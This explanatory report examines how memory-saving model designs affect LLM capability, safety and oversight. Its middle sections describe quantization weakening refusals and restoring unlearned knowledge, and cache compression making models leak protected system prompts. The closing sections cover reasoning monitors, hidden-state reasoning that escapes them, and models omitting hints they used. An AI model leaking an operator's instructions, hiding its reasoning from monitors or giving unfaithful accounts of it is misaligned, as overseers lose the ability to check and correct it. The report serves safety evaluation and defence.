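Moonshot got better results with linear attention. In October 2025 it reported that Kimi Linear outperformed a model with latent attention in every layer on both short and long inputs, after the same training. Kimi Linear keeps full attention in about a quarter of its layers, twice M1's share. It also overwrites old values, while M1's simpler rule only fades old information and adds new. Either difference could explain why the two companies disagree, and so could scale, since Kimi Linear uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Moonshot has since built the much larger K3 with nearly the same mix of layers, which suggests it saw no serious problem, but a comparison at that size would be better evidence.

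DeepSeek found no substantial loss when it added token selection to V3.1. It trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the first step and saw no systematic weakness in internal tests. But it warns that the model might select the wrong entries in untested situations.

Heavier sharing of the cache might have limited V4.1-Flash's gains on long documents. Its base version scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of reasoning over long documents, barely above V4-Flash's 44.7 and well below V4-Pro's 51.5. On MMLU-Pro, which uses short questions, it gained nearly 6 points over V4-Flash. The difference could also come from the new training data, which might have helped more with short questions. Comparing the model with a full-attention version would show which explanation is right, but DeepSeek has not published one.

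### Fewer bits per number

The effect of lower precision depends on the number of bits, whether the model trained with the rounding, and the task. In 2025 Anmol Mekala and colleagues rounded five Llama and Qwen models after training and tested them on long inputs and long answers. The 8-bit versions lost about 0.8% of their accuracy on average. The 4-bit versions lost much more on some tasks with long inputs, up to 59%, and the losses tended to be larger when the input was not in English. The losses also varied greatly between models. With one 4-bit format, Llama 3.1 70B lost 32% on a task where Qwen2.5-72B lost little.

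Automatic tests can understate the damage from quantization. In 2024 Kelly Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found that quantization hurt models' performance most in languages with non-Latin scripts. For Japanese, automatic tests showed an average drop of 1.7%, but people judging answers to realistic requests found a drop of 16%.

Ruikang Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that models lost almost no reasoning ability with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Using fewer bits brought a serious risk of errors, and the outcome depended on the model's size and the difficulty of the problem. Other 4-bit formats can reduce performance somewhat. In Lee and colleagues' test of the NVFP4 format, performance fell most on school mathematics.

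All these studies rounded models after training. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's quantization-aware training should reduce the losses. But a model relies on its KV cache most when the input is long, and DeepSeek gives no scores by input length or language for V4.1-Flash's 4-bit cache. (The low MGSM score has another cause, because DeepSeek introduced the 4-bit cache only after pretraining.)

Combining two ways of saving memory can cause problems that neither causes alone. MiniMax found that linear attention is far more sensitive to low precision than full attention is, and its M1 model had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that a rounding error in a KV cache affects only one token's entry, while an error in a linear layer's state carries over into later updates.

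### Which losses hold up

| Design choice | Ability at risk | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer total parameters | Recall of obscure facts | Established. Tools may make up for part of it |
| Many experts with little training text | Mathematics and programming | Established in small models. More text probably repairs it |
| Linear attention in most layers | Multi-hop reasoning | MiniMax reported it without scores, and Moonshot found no loss with more full attention |
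| Sliding windows added to an existing model | Retrieval and learning from long inputs | Established at MiniMax. Long further training did not repair it |
| Sparse attention | Retrieval from long inputs | Training repairs nearly all of it at 128,000 tokens. Evidence at a million tokens is thin |
| 8-bit weights | None in particular | Losses are usually negligible |
| 4-bit weights, rounded after training | Long inputs and languages in non-Latin scripts | Established for some models, mostly in tests that few developers publish |
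| 4-bit weights or cache, with training | Probably the same abilities | Developers report small losses but few detailed results |

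## Do memory-saving designs weaken safety training?

Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits can weaken its safety training, but the effect is inconsistent. Storing weights in 8 bits usually changes little, storing them in 4 bits can make a model refuse less or more often, and storing them in fewer than 4 bits often does serious damage. Rounding can also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. Discarding parts of the KV cache can make a model break some of its operator's rules. There is much less evidence on mixtures of experts.

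Safety training targets several kinds of behaviour, which researchers test separately. Refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmful requests. They must also include a matching set of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA use questions that invite common misconceptions, and bias tests such as BBQ check whether a model relies on stereotypes. Other tests check whether a model obeys the system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or help with weapons, and researchers test it by asking the model for that knowledge.

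### Rounding the weights

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the model's text scored about as well as before or better, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The 4-bit Q4_K_M format from llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, as did the program's 5-, 6- and 8-bit formats.

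With GPTQ, refusals fell most in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, where they dropped by 68 points. They fell by 21 points in Llama 3.2 3B and 12 in Mistral 7B. Larger models may therefore lose less, but these results are weak evidence about models the size of DeepSeek's. Kadadekar also measured truthfulness and bias. No quality score moved in the same direction as any safety measure in all six models, so developers still need to run the safety tests even if a rounded model writes well.

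Rounding can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave Llama 3.2 3B 400 prompts written to get round refusals. The model complied with 45.0% of them in 16 bits and 34.8% in 4 bits. Its refusals of harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. But in a harsher stress test, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose after rounding, from 18.0% to 24.2%, as judged by an AI. By Kaya's own labels, the rise was 19 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

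In the stress test, rounding to 8 bits did not significantly change any of the three models' overall rates, but it changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, about equally in both directions. A few prompts that the original model refused and the rounded one answered are therefore weak evidence that rounding made the model less safe.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. One set of test models had the rounding errors shuffled within small blocks of weights, and another had them replaced with random noise. On average, both sets behaved almost like the originals. Reversing the sign of every rounding error moved the estimated effect in the opposite direction. Halving the errors still cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, although its predictions of ordinary text hardly changed.

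The result therefore depends on the exact rounding errors, which differ between formats and even between two programs that use the same method. This may be why audits disagree. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), which covered 66 quantized models, found no method that was consistently safest, according to Kaya. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit models were sometimes at least as trustworthy as the originals.

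Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, reported greater harm, but rounding probably caused only part of it. Llama 2 7B originally complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. Some quantization methods retrain the model briefly to recover its quality, and after three such methods with ordinary chat data, the 4-bit versions complied with 17% to 42%. The 8-bit versions did at most 1.8 points better, which suggests that the retraining did most of the damage. (Harmful material in the retraining data made the results far worse.)

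AWQ doesn't retrain the model. Under six sampling settings that make refusals less reliable, it raised Llama 2's compliance by 4.5 to 17.3 points at 4 bits and by nearly as much at 8 bits. The 8-bit result is hard to reconcile with the tiny changes Kadadekar and Kaya found at that precision, and may be partly due to the unusual sampling settings.

The table collects some of the changes measured after rounding. A plus sign means that the model complied with more harmful requests.

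| Model | Rounding | Test | Study | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit GPTQ | AdvBench | Kadadekar | +68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit AWQ | AdvBench | Kadadekar | +23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit AWQ | WildJailbreak | Kaya | +1 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit, simple rounding | WildJailbreak | Kaya | −10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8-bit, simple rounding | WildJailbreak | Kaya | −1 (not significant) |
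| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit, simple rounding | Stress test | Kaya | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Q4_K_M | Stress test | Kaya | −1 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 7B | 4-bit AWQ | Harmful requests, six sampling settings | Chen and colleagues | +5 to +17 |
| Gemma 7B | 4-bit AWQ | Harmful requests, six sampling settings | Chen and colleagues | +6 to +8 |

Refusal rates can differ more between models than they change with rounding. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests. Before rounding, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits changed each model's rate by much less than the gap between the highest and lowest. Meditron-7B, which had the lowest rate and no training in following instructions, fell from 10.2% to 7.3% at 4 bits.

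Chen and colleagues also developed a repair called Q-resafe. It gives the same prompts to the original and the rounded model, then trains the rounded one to prefer the original's answers. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, which it finds by multiplying each weight by its gradient. Q-resafe brought the 4-bit versions of Llama 2 down to about 2% compliance. Ordinary preference training on all the weights worked just as well but took three to eight times as long, so choosing the weights mainly saves time.

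For AWQ, Q-resafe instead leaves the important weights in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits. This kept Llama 2's compliance within 1.3 points of the original model's. If Chen and colleagues left 60% of the weights in 16 bits, which is their default, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory saving.

Most of these experiments round a model after its safety training. DeepSeek and Moonshot use quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding, so later safety training acts on the same rounded weights that users will receive. This should prevent much of the harm. However, one of the three retraining methods above also simulates rounding, and Llama 2 still became less safe when retrained with it. The chat data used for retraining were harmless but weren't chosen to teach refusal, so simulated rounding probably protects refusals only if the training includes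 safety examples.

### Why rounding can restore forgotten knowledge

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained models to forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels without losing other knowledge. The models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

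The proposed explanation is that the edit is smaller than the rounding step. In a simple integer format with N bits,

step = largest weight in the block ÷ 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, the 4-bit step is 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to zero and the edit is lost. With 8 bits, the step is about 1.6, so 3 becomes 3.1, 8 becomes 7.8, and the edit remains. Developers keep unlearning edits small to protect the model's other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues note that unlearning typically uses a learning rate of about 0.00001, at least ten times lower than in ordinary training.

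This can't be the whole explanation, because some weights lie close to the boundary between two rounded values. If an edit is a hundredth of a step, about 1% of weights cross a boundary, and each of those moves by a full step. Averaged over many weights, the rounded model changes about as much as the original did. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) makes this argument, then identifies another cause in the unlearning software.

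The software stores weights in BF16, in which a weight of 0.005 can change only in steps of about 0.00003. An update of 0.00001 is less than half a step, so the software rounds it away, and does the same at every later update. In the code that Zhang and colleagues used, 83% of the weights never changed. Nearly all the weights that did change were smaller than about 0.004, and coarse 4-bit formats round weights that small to zero or close to it.

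Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software rounds its updates, making it round up or down at random so that small updates add up over time. They stopped each run when its privacy score came closest to that of a model that had never seen the text. With the original software, rounding the model to a 4-bit format raised its score for repeating the news articles word for word from 9 to 34. With random rounding of updates, the score rose from 11 to 13. Random rounding needed different training settings, and with the old settings some models also lost knowledge they should have kept.

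*QUAIL* (2026) reports that over 99.9% of weights have the same 4-bit value before and after ordinary unlearning, and presents this as support for the step-size explanation. But the figure is consistent with both explanations, because tiny changes would move very few weights across a rounding boundary even if their average effect survived rounding.

Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, a repair that makes larger changes but only in the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Adding SURE to one unlearning method cut the 4-bit model's score for repeating Harry Potter from 70.9 to 16.1, close to the 13.6 of a 4-bit model never trained on the novels. It also cut the model's score on related knowledge it should have kept, from 50.4 to 34.9. *QUAIL* instead trains the model until its outputs have changed by a set margin. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*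 (2026) puts the edit into a small set of added weights. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can shift slightly without the knowledge returning.

These failures mostly involve text that researchers had recently trained into the model. The results for dangerous knowledge are more reassuring. *KUDA* (2026) removed hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark, and rounding to 4 bits did not consistently bring it back, though the model became somewhat worse at other tasks. Yuan and Yuan also found no severe return of knowledge on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, even with the original software; the score went from 34.0% to 33.4%. But RMU, a method first proposed for hazardous knowledge, failed on the Harry Potter text, where the score for repeating it rose from 14.2 to 50.5 at 4 bits.

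### Smaller caches and the operator's rules

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the KV cache instead of the weights and gave several models 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

| Model | Unrounded cache | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
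| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5 | 36.2 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 6.6 |

Storing the cache at 4 bits hardly changed overall refusal rates, but it did change individual answers. DeepSeek-7B refused 166 requests with the full cache and 159 with the 4-bit one. It complied with about 22 requests it had refused with the full cache, and refused about 15 it had complied with. A particular rule could therefore fail even though the average looks fine. The results are mildly encouraging for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 4-bit cache, but the tested models are much smaller and use ordinary attention.

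Discarding cache entries is riskier, because it can remove one instruction and leave another. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested the effect of compressing only the system prompt, which contained a task and a rule against revealing the prompt. Models still did the task well at very high compression, but they began revealing the prompt at lower levels. At extreme compression they revealed less again, because too little of the prompt was left to repeat. An operator who checked only whether the model still did its task would miss this failure.

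A likely reason is that many compression methods keep the entries that receive the most attention. A rule about rare requests receives little attention until such a request arrives, and by then the method may have deleted the rule's entries.

The simplest remedy would be to exempt the system prompt from compression. A 1,000-token prompt takes up less than 1% of the cache in a 131,072-token conversation. If the rest of the cache shrank tenfold, keeping the prompt whole would make the compressed cache about 7% larger than if the prompt were compressed too. An operator could also discard the same share of entries from every instruction, so that none is entirely lost.

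The sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2 should be less prone to this problem, because a rule it skips at one step stays in the cache for the next. But the indexer may still fail to select the rule when it matters.

### Do a few experts handle refusals?

If refusals depended on a few experts, damage to those experts could weaken a model's safety while leaving most of its abilities intact. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared which experts three models chose for harmful and harmless prompts. A few experts accounted for much of the difference in OLMoE and OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, while the difference was spread more widely in Mixtral. The paper measures this spread by entropy, which is higher when more experts share the difference. Entropy was 1.42 for gpt-oss, 1.66 for OLMoE and 3.17 for Mixtral when only each router's first choice was counted. The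 gap was smaller when every chosen expert was counted, with 2.20 for gpt-oss, 2.80 for OLMoE and 3.15 for Mixtral.

Mixtral has only 8 large experts per layer, compared with 32 in gpt-oss and 64 in OLMoE, so each of its experts probably handles many subjects. If that explains the result, refusals could be more concentrated in newer models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which have hundreds of experts per layer. But three models are too few to establish a trend.

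Harmful prompts are often about chemistry or hacking, and routers tend to send different subjects to different experts, so a router may choose different experts for harmful prompts even if those experts don't produce the refusals. *SAFEx* (2025) looks for experts that are critical to safety and treats reliance on them as a weakness of mixture-of-experts models. A developer could try to reduce that reliance by switching off random experts during safety training, so that the model learns to refuse without depending on any particular one. This might lower the model's quality, since the router couldn't always use the best experts.

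### Government tests of Chinese models

Comparisons between companies' models provide evidence from full-scale models, but they can't isolate the effect of a design. The main ones come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST in September 2025, announced the centre's results on DeepSeek. Given prompts designed to defeat refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as US models to follow malicious instructions when working as an agent.

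CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable to a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai). None of 31 publicly known attacks made GLM-5.2 obey malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. It also held out longer than other open models against attacks designed for it, though not as long as closed US models. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's model similarly did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

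Scarce hardware and memory-saving designs probably do not explain DeepSeek's poor results. Zhipu faces the same export controls and relied on Huawei chips for GLM-5, yet GLM-5.2 did not do badly. American developers also use many of the same designs. The gap between DeepSeek and Zhipu more likely comes from differences in safety training, or from progress in the nine months between the tests.

CAISI's safety tests in the GLM-5.2 report also compared more than the models. CAISI left on the US companies' separate filters, which can block a request or an answer whatever the model does. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai's service might use. This is a fair comparison of what users can get, but a poor test of the models' training. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 only in 8 bits, the version Z.ai appears to serve, so the results can't show whether rounding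 affected safety.

Training data and law also differ. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, or training on the output of Anthropic's models. If he is right, K3 may have learned abilities from that output without equivalent safety training. Chinese regulators give particular weight to political content, which may affect where companies direct their safety work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also runs the export controls on chips, so the US government has an interest in the outcome. This is a reason to rely more on CAISI's detailed results than on its headlines.

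To isolate the effect of a design, one developer would have to train pairs of models on the same data with the same safety training, changing only the design. One pair could compare a dense model with a mixture of experts, and another could compare a model trained with 16-bit weights to one trained with 4-bit weights. Each version would need several runs with different random starting weights, to show how much safety scores vary by chance. The developer would test all the models without outside filters, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and on truthfulness, bias, system prompts and unlearned knowledge.

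Repeating the comparison with twice as much safety training would show whether the extra training can make up for a design's weakness. The tests would also need enough prompts to measure changes in compliance precisely. With 400 prompts, Kaya could measure a change to within about 4 percentage points. Measuring it to within 2 points would take about 1,600 prompts, if answers varied as much as they did in Kaya's tests.

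## Do these designs make models harder to test and monitor?

Memory-saving designs make models somewhat harder to test, because hosts can run the same weights in many ways, some of which change the answers. However, many of the largest measured differences come from wrong settings unrelated to memory. These designs have hurt monitoring less so far. More efficient decoding has made long written reasoning practical, and the leading open models still reason in text that people can read. Researchers have not settled whether mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret than dense models.

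### The model tested and the model served

An evaluator usually tests one copy of a model, but people may use an open model through dozens of hosts, companies that run its weights and sell access. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 hosts for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 among the 29 on AI Ping, the routing service they work for. The hosts differed in speed and in how much context they accepted, but the study did not compare the quality of their answers.

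Each host also chooses its own number formats, cache settings and kernels (the small programs that carry out operations on the chip). Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that large models are expensive to serve, which gives hosts an incentive to run a smaller or quantized version.

In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics through 11 hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores from 36.7% to 93.3%. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, had the lowest score, probably because of compression to save memory. Microsoft's Azure instead lost points because its outdated software ignored the setting for reasoning effort and always ran the model at medium effort. Microsoft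 fixed this, and Azure's score rose from 80% to 93.3% within days.

Moonshot AI checks hosts of its Kimi models by sending each one 4,000 requests that may require a tool call, a structured message from the model to other software. In the November 2025 results of its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the share of tool calls in the required format ranged from 72% to 100% across hosts of one version of K2. The open-source programs vLLM and SGLang scored 76% and 73%, and four of the commercial hosts scored about 72%, so those hosts may simply have been running standard software without a filter that enforces the format. Moonshot competes with these hosts, but it published half of the test requests so that others can repeat the check.

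In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traced many complaints about a later model to wrong sampling settings but also found widespread differences that were harder to explain. Its newer test suite includes mathematics problems with very long answers, because short tests miss cache bugs and damage from quantization. The suite takes about 15 hours on 16 H20s, so few customers will run it before choosing a host.

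In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the effect of the serving program. They ran the same 16-bit weights on one H100, one request at a time, and always took the most likely token. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for personal computers. By default, Ollama penalizes repeated words and adds an extra token to the start of the prompt. Removing only the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

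Three other programs came within 0.3 points of the reference, so their speed optimizations barely affected this average. But on a test of 198 difficult science questions, turning off Ollama's reuse of saved caches changed the score by 3.5 points, or a net seven questions. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat refusals, varied by 8.9 points between programs. A safety result therefore applies to a model together with its serving software, but Pape and colleagues found that researchers often don't report which software they used.

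### Detecting a changed model

Anyone with a trusted copy of an open model can check a host's work. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed the host's answer into the trusted copy and compare the two token by token. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the host and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise. The checker then calculates

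gap = (s + T × g for the checker's choice) − (s + T × g for the host's choice)

where s is a token's score in the trusted copy, g is its noise and T is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. The gap is zero when both choose the same token, as they do more than 98% of the time if the host is honest. The checker already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, as in prefill.

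This test identified 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 output tokens, but it needed up to a few thousand to detect an 8-bit KV cache. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, ordinary differences between A100 and H200 chips partly hid the smallest change tested, a slightly higher temperature. When the host and the checker used the same kind of chip, the test worked about as well as it did on a dense model.

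Karvonen and colleagues also audited five services that host Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output closely matched the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit version, as advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. So the test can detect that a service differs from the reference, but a large gap doesn't prove its answers are worse.

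Zhu and colleagues' test, which doesn't need a shared seed, generates many answers with the trusted copy and checks where the host's answer ranks among them. Over many prompts, an honest host's ranks should be spread evenly. Neither method helps customers of closed models, who have no trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues note that a bug in Anthropic's service went undetected for weeks, even though it sometimes made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

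### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Even an honest host can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the American company Thinking Machines, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

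In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it disappears.

Kernels often add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so other users' traffic can alter the last digits of a calculation. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token. In a mixture of experts, it can also change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen, as small numerical differences between the generator and trainer do in reinforcement learning. Some services also limit how many tokens an expert accepts at once, so other users' requests can directly affect which experts a token reaches.

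In 2025 Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, these kernels took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, according to tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (2026).

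Small differences can add up to a different test result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of chips. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (2026), Higton, Tucker and Barrie had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time, while the labels never changed on the researchers' own hardware. For five of the eight models, most of the variation on OpenRouter arose within single hosts.

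DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for V4. When there are few users, a chip normally splits one long context among several of its processing units, and the order of additions depends on the number of pieces. DeepSeek instead uses two attention programs. One handles each conversation on a single unit. The other splits conversations between units when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead for attention as negligible and reports that the matrix multiplication kernels match or beat the usual method in most major cases.

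These kernels help a tester who wants to know whether a new safety measure changed an answer, because they rule out other users' traffic as the cause. They don't guarantee the same answer on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, or from a host that uses different kernels.

### Rebuilding part of the cache approximately

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has another source of variation, which batch-invariant kernels can't remove. Between turns of a conversation, DeepSeek keeps the main cache for at least 72 hours, but it keeps the encoder's sliding windows for only a few minutes and never stores the decoder's. Discarding windows early cuts long-term storage almost in half, but the service may have to rebuild the windows when the user returns.

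An exact rebuild is expensive. A window covers 128 tokens, but its contents depend on the layer below, whose window reached up to 128 tokens further back. Over the encoder's 20 layers, this dependence extends back about

20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens

DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 tokens and leaves anything earlier out of their windows. The reprocessed tokens can still read the main cache, so the model loses some local detail but not the rest of the conversation. The table shows when this approximation applies.

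| Situation | Encoder windows | Decoder windows |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Exact | Approximate |
| User replies within a few minutes | Usually still stored | Approximate |
| User replies after the windows expire | Approximate | Approximate |

Two users who send the same messages can therefore get different answers because one took a longer break. The effect can persist because the service uses the approximate windows to compute main-cache entries for the new message and keeps those entries.

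DeepSeek found that both approximations had a negligible effect on quality, and it simulated the decoder's approximation during later training so that the model could adapt. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also warns that the limits of the new design's robustness "have yet to be fully characterized", and that approximate rebuilding might cause failures in untested cases. DeepSeek plans more tests of conversations that resume from a saved cache.

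Outside evaluators could easily miss such failures. A test that uses only single, fresh prompts never triggers the encoder's rebuild, and an evaluator who runs the downloaded weights may use software that makes no approximations. A better test would run the same long conversations on the live service with and without a break, placing the break soon after an important instruction.

### Readable and hidden reasoning

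A person or another model can read the steps a reasoning model writes out and look for signs of cheating or harmful plans. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued that this is a valuable but fragile way to oversee models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps that build on one another it can do before it produces a token. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. At least some of its reasoning on hard tasks should therefore appear in the text.

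This would no longer hold if a model could pass its hidden state, the list of numbers inside it, directly to the next step. Developers have some reason to try this for efficiency, because a hidden state can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a list of 7,168 16-bit numbers, the length used in DeepSeek-V3, can hold about 115,000 bits. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model to reason this way. It used about 8 tokens or hidden steps per school mathematics problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning, but solved only 34% of the problems instead of 43%.

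The memory savings are smaller than one would expect from the number of bits. In Meta's design, each hidden step runs the whole model and reads as many weights as generating a written token, so the method saves bandwidth only if it needs fewer hidden steps than written tokens. Training is also harder, because hidden steps have to run one after another, while chips can process reasoning that has already been written all at once, as in prefill. Ordinary speculative decoding wouldn't work on hidden steps, because it checks drafted tokens and hidden steps produce none.

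Pressure to write less is already common. When DeepSeek trains V4.1-Flash by reinforcement learning, it subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = the smaller of C and k × (reasoning tokens ÷ reference length)

C is the maximum penalty. The factor k shrinks exponentially as the requested effort rises, so the model learns to write briefly at low effort and at greater length at high effort. Users also have a reason to choose less than the maximum effort of 100, because settings of 60 to 80 give most of its accuracy with less than half the tokens.

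Shorter reasoning may make models harder to monitor. In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors generally did better with longer reasoning, and that a smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, although it used more computing power overall. But even long reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

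Memory-saving designs let models write long reasoning using much less memory. 30,000 tokens of reasoning take up 9.8 gigabytes in Llama 3 70B's cache, but 27 megabytes in V4.1-Flash's main cache. DeepSeek presents V4's efficient handling of long contexts as a way to make longer reasoning more practical. A developer with such a small cache has less reason to give up written reasoning to save memory, though each token still takes time to write.

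As of late 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a model that reasons mainly in hidden states. V4.1-Flash reasons in ordinary tokens. Developers of closed models publish too little about their designs for outsiders to be sure how those models reason.

### Looking inside a mixture of experts

Unlike a dense model, a mixture of experts gives researchers a record of which parts of the model handled each token. The record is most useful if experts specialize in recognizable subjects, and the evidence on that is mixed. In 2024, Mistral found no clear division by topic among Mixtral's experts, although the routers responded to grammar and formatting. The same year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found much clearer specialization by subject in OLMoE, whose experts are smaller and more numerous.

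Two other experiments suggest that having more, smaller experts helps. Jungwoo Park and colleagues (2024) built Monet, a family of small models with 262,144 tiny experts per layer. Removing the experts associated with a subject lowered a model's scores in that subject but had little effect on its scores in others. Marmik Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that in toy models, each internal feature was more likely to represent a single concept when a smaller share of the experts was active. Both experiments used models much smaller than DeepSeek's.

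The number of experts makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro harder to study. It has 384 routed experts in each of 61 layers, or 23,424 in total, and each expert processes one token in 64 on average. A researcher would need about 64 times as much text to observe an expert as often as the corresponding part of a dense model. Some methods avoid this problem by studying the lists of numbers that pass between layers, but V4 has four such lists per token, while most models have one.

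Another kind of sparsity, in which nearly all of a model's weights are zero, helps interpretability more clearly. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models this way. The parts responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted text equally well, so researchers could trace them by hand. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because today's chips process scattered weights inefficiently.

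With sparse attention, the software can also log which past entries each layer selects. In principle, a monitor could use this log to check whether the model read a safety rule before acting. But in V4.1-Flash, each entry contains information from earlier tokens, so a passage can influence an answer even if no layer selects its entry.
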